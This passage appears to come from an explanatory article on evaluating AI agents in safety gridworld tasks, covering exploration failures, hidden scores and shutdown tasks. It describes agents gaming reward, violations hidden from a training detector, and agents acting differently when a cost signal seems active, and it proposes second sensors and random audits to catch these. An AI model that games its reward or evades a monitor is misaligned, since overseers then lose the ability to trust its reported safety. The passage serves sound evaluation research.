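The trained models earned nearly the same reward as the other model, but they stepped back and forth on one tile while it completed laps. Çağatan and Zhao blame poor exploration, because the trained models settled on this behavior before they had tried a lap. They tried more detailed feedback on individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory and an entropy bonus, mostly on other tasks, and none of these solved the problem. Better exploration might not have been enough in this race, because both behaviors earn the same reward, so training would not favor laps even in an agent that had tried both.

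Missing instructions also explain part of the problem in models not trained on the task. Their prompts showed the map and the possible actions but did not state the goal. Telling another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0, closing more than half the gap to the best model.

A hidden score can also mislead. In a task about being switched off, an agent gets a good hidden score if it doesn't avoid a tile that may shut it down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well, but its written reasoning showed that it mistook the tile for an item to collect. The score was correct, but it wasn't evidence that the model would accept being switched off in other situations. Of these checks, only reading or watching complete episodes would have caught this.

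The 2017 performance functions also combine task performance and safety in one number, so an idle agent can score lower than an unsafe one that reaches the goal. Testing a constraint therefore still requires counting violations separately.

Suppose the limit is a violation in at most 1% of episodes, and the penalised agent passes because the detector used in training records violations in only four of 1,000 fresh episodes. A second sensor finds the same four and 21 more, so the agent fails with 25. The training detector missed 84% of these violations. The tester should run both sensors on the unpenalised control too. If the training detector misses only 10% of the control's violations, training has probably moved the penalised agent's violations to where that detector doesn't register them.

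Without a second sensor, people can watch a random sample of the episodes that the detector passed. If they find no violations in 100 episodes, then with 95% confidence, at most 3% of the passed episodes contain a violation the viewers would have recognised. Episodes with the highest returns or unusual lengths are also worth watching, but they can't go into the estimate because they aren't chosen at random.

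The tester should then repeat the count on new layouts and starting positions. If the agent can tell when the cost signal is active, the tester should make the signal appear inactive in some test episodes while the second sensor keeps recording.

An evaluator stops being independent once someone trains on its results. Fan and colleagues used their benchmark's safety labels to fine-tune a robot policy, and the policy's safety rate on one set of tasks rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three seeds. The robot may have become safer, but the researchers used the same rules to label the training data and to score the result. A stronger test would use rules or human reviewers that were not involved in the fine-tuning. Choosing penalty weights or checkpoints by the evaluator's score also makes it less independent, because each choice favours policies whose violations the evaluator misses.
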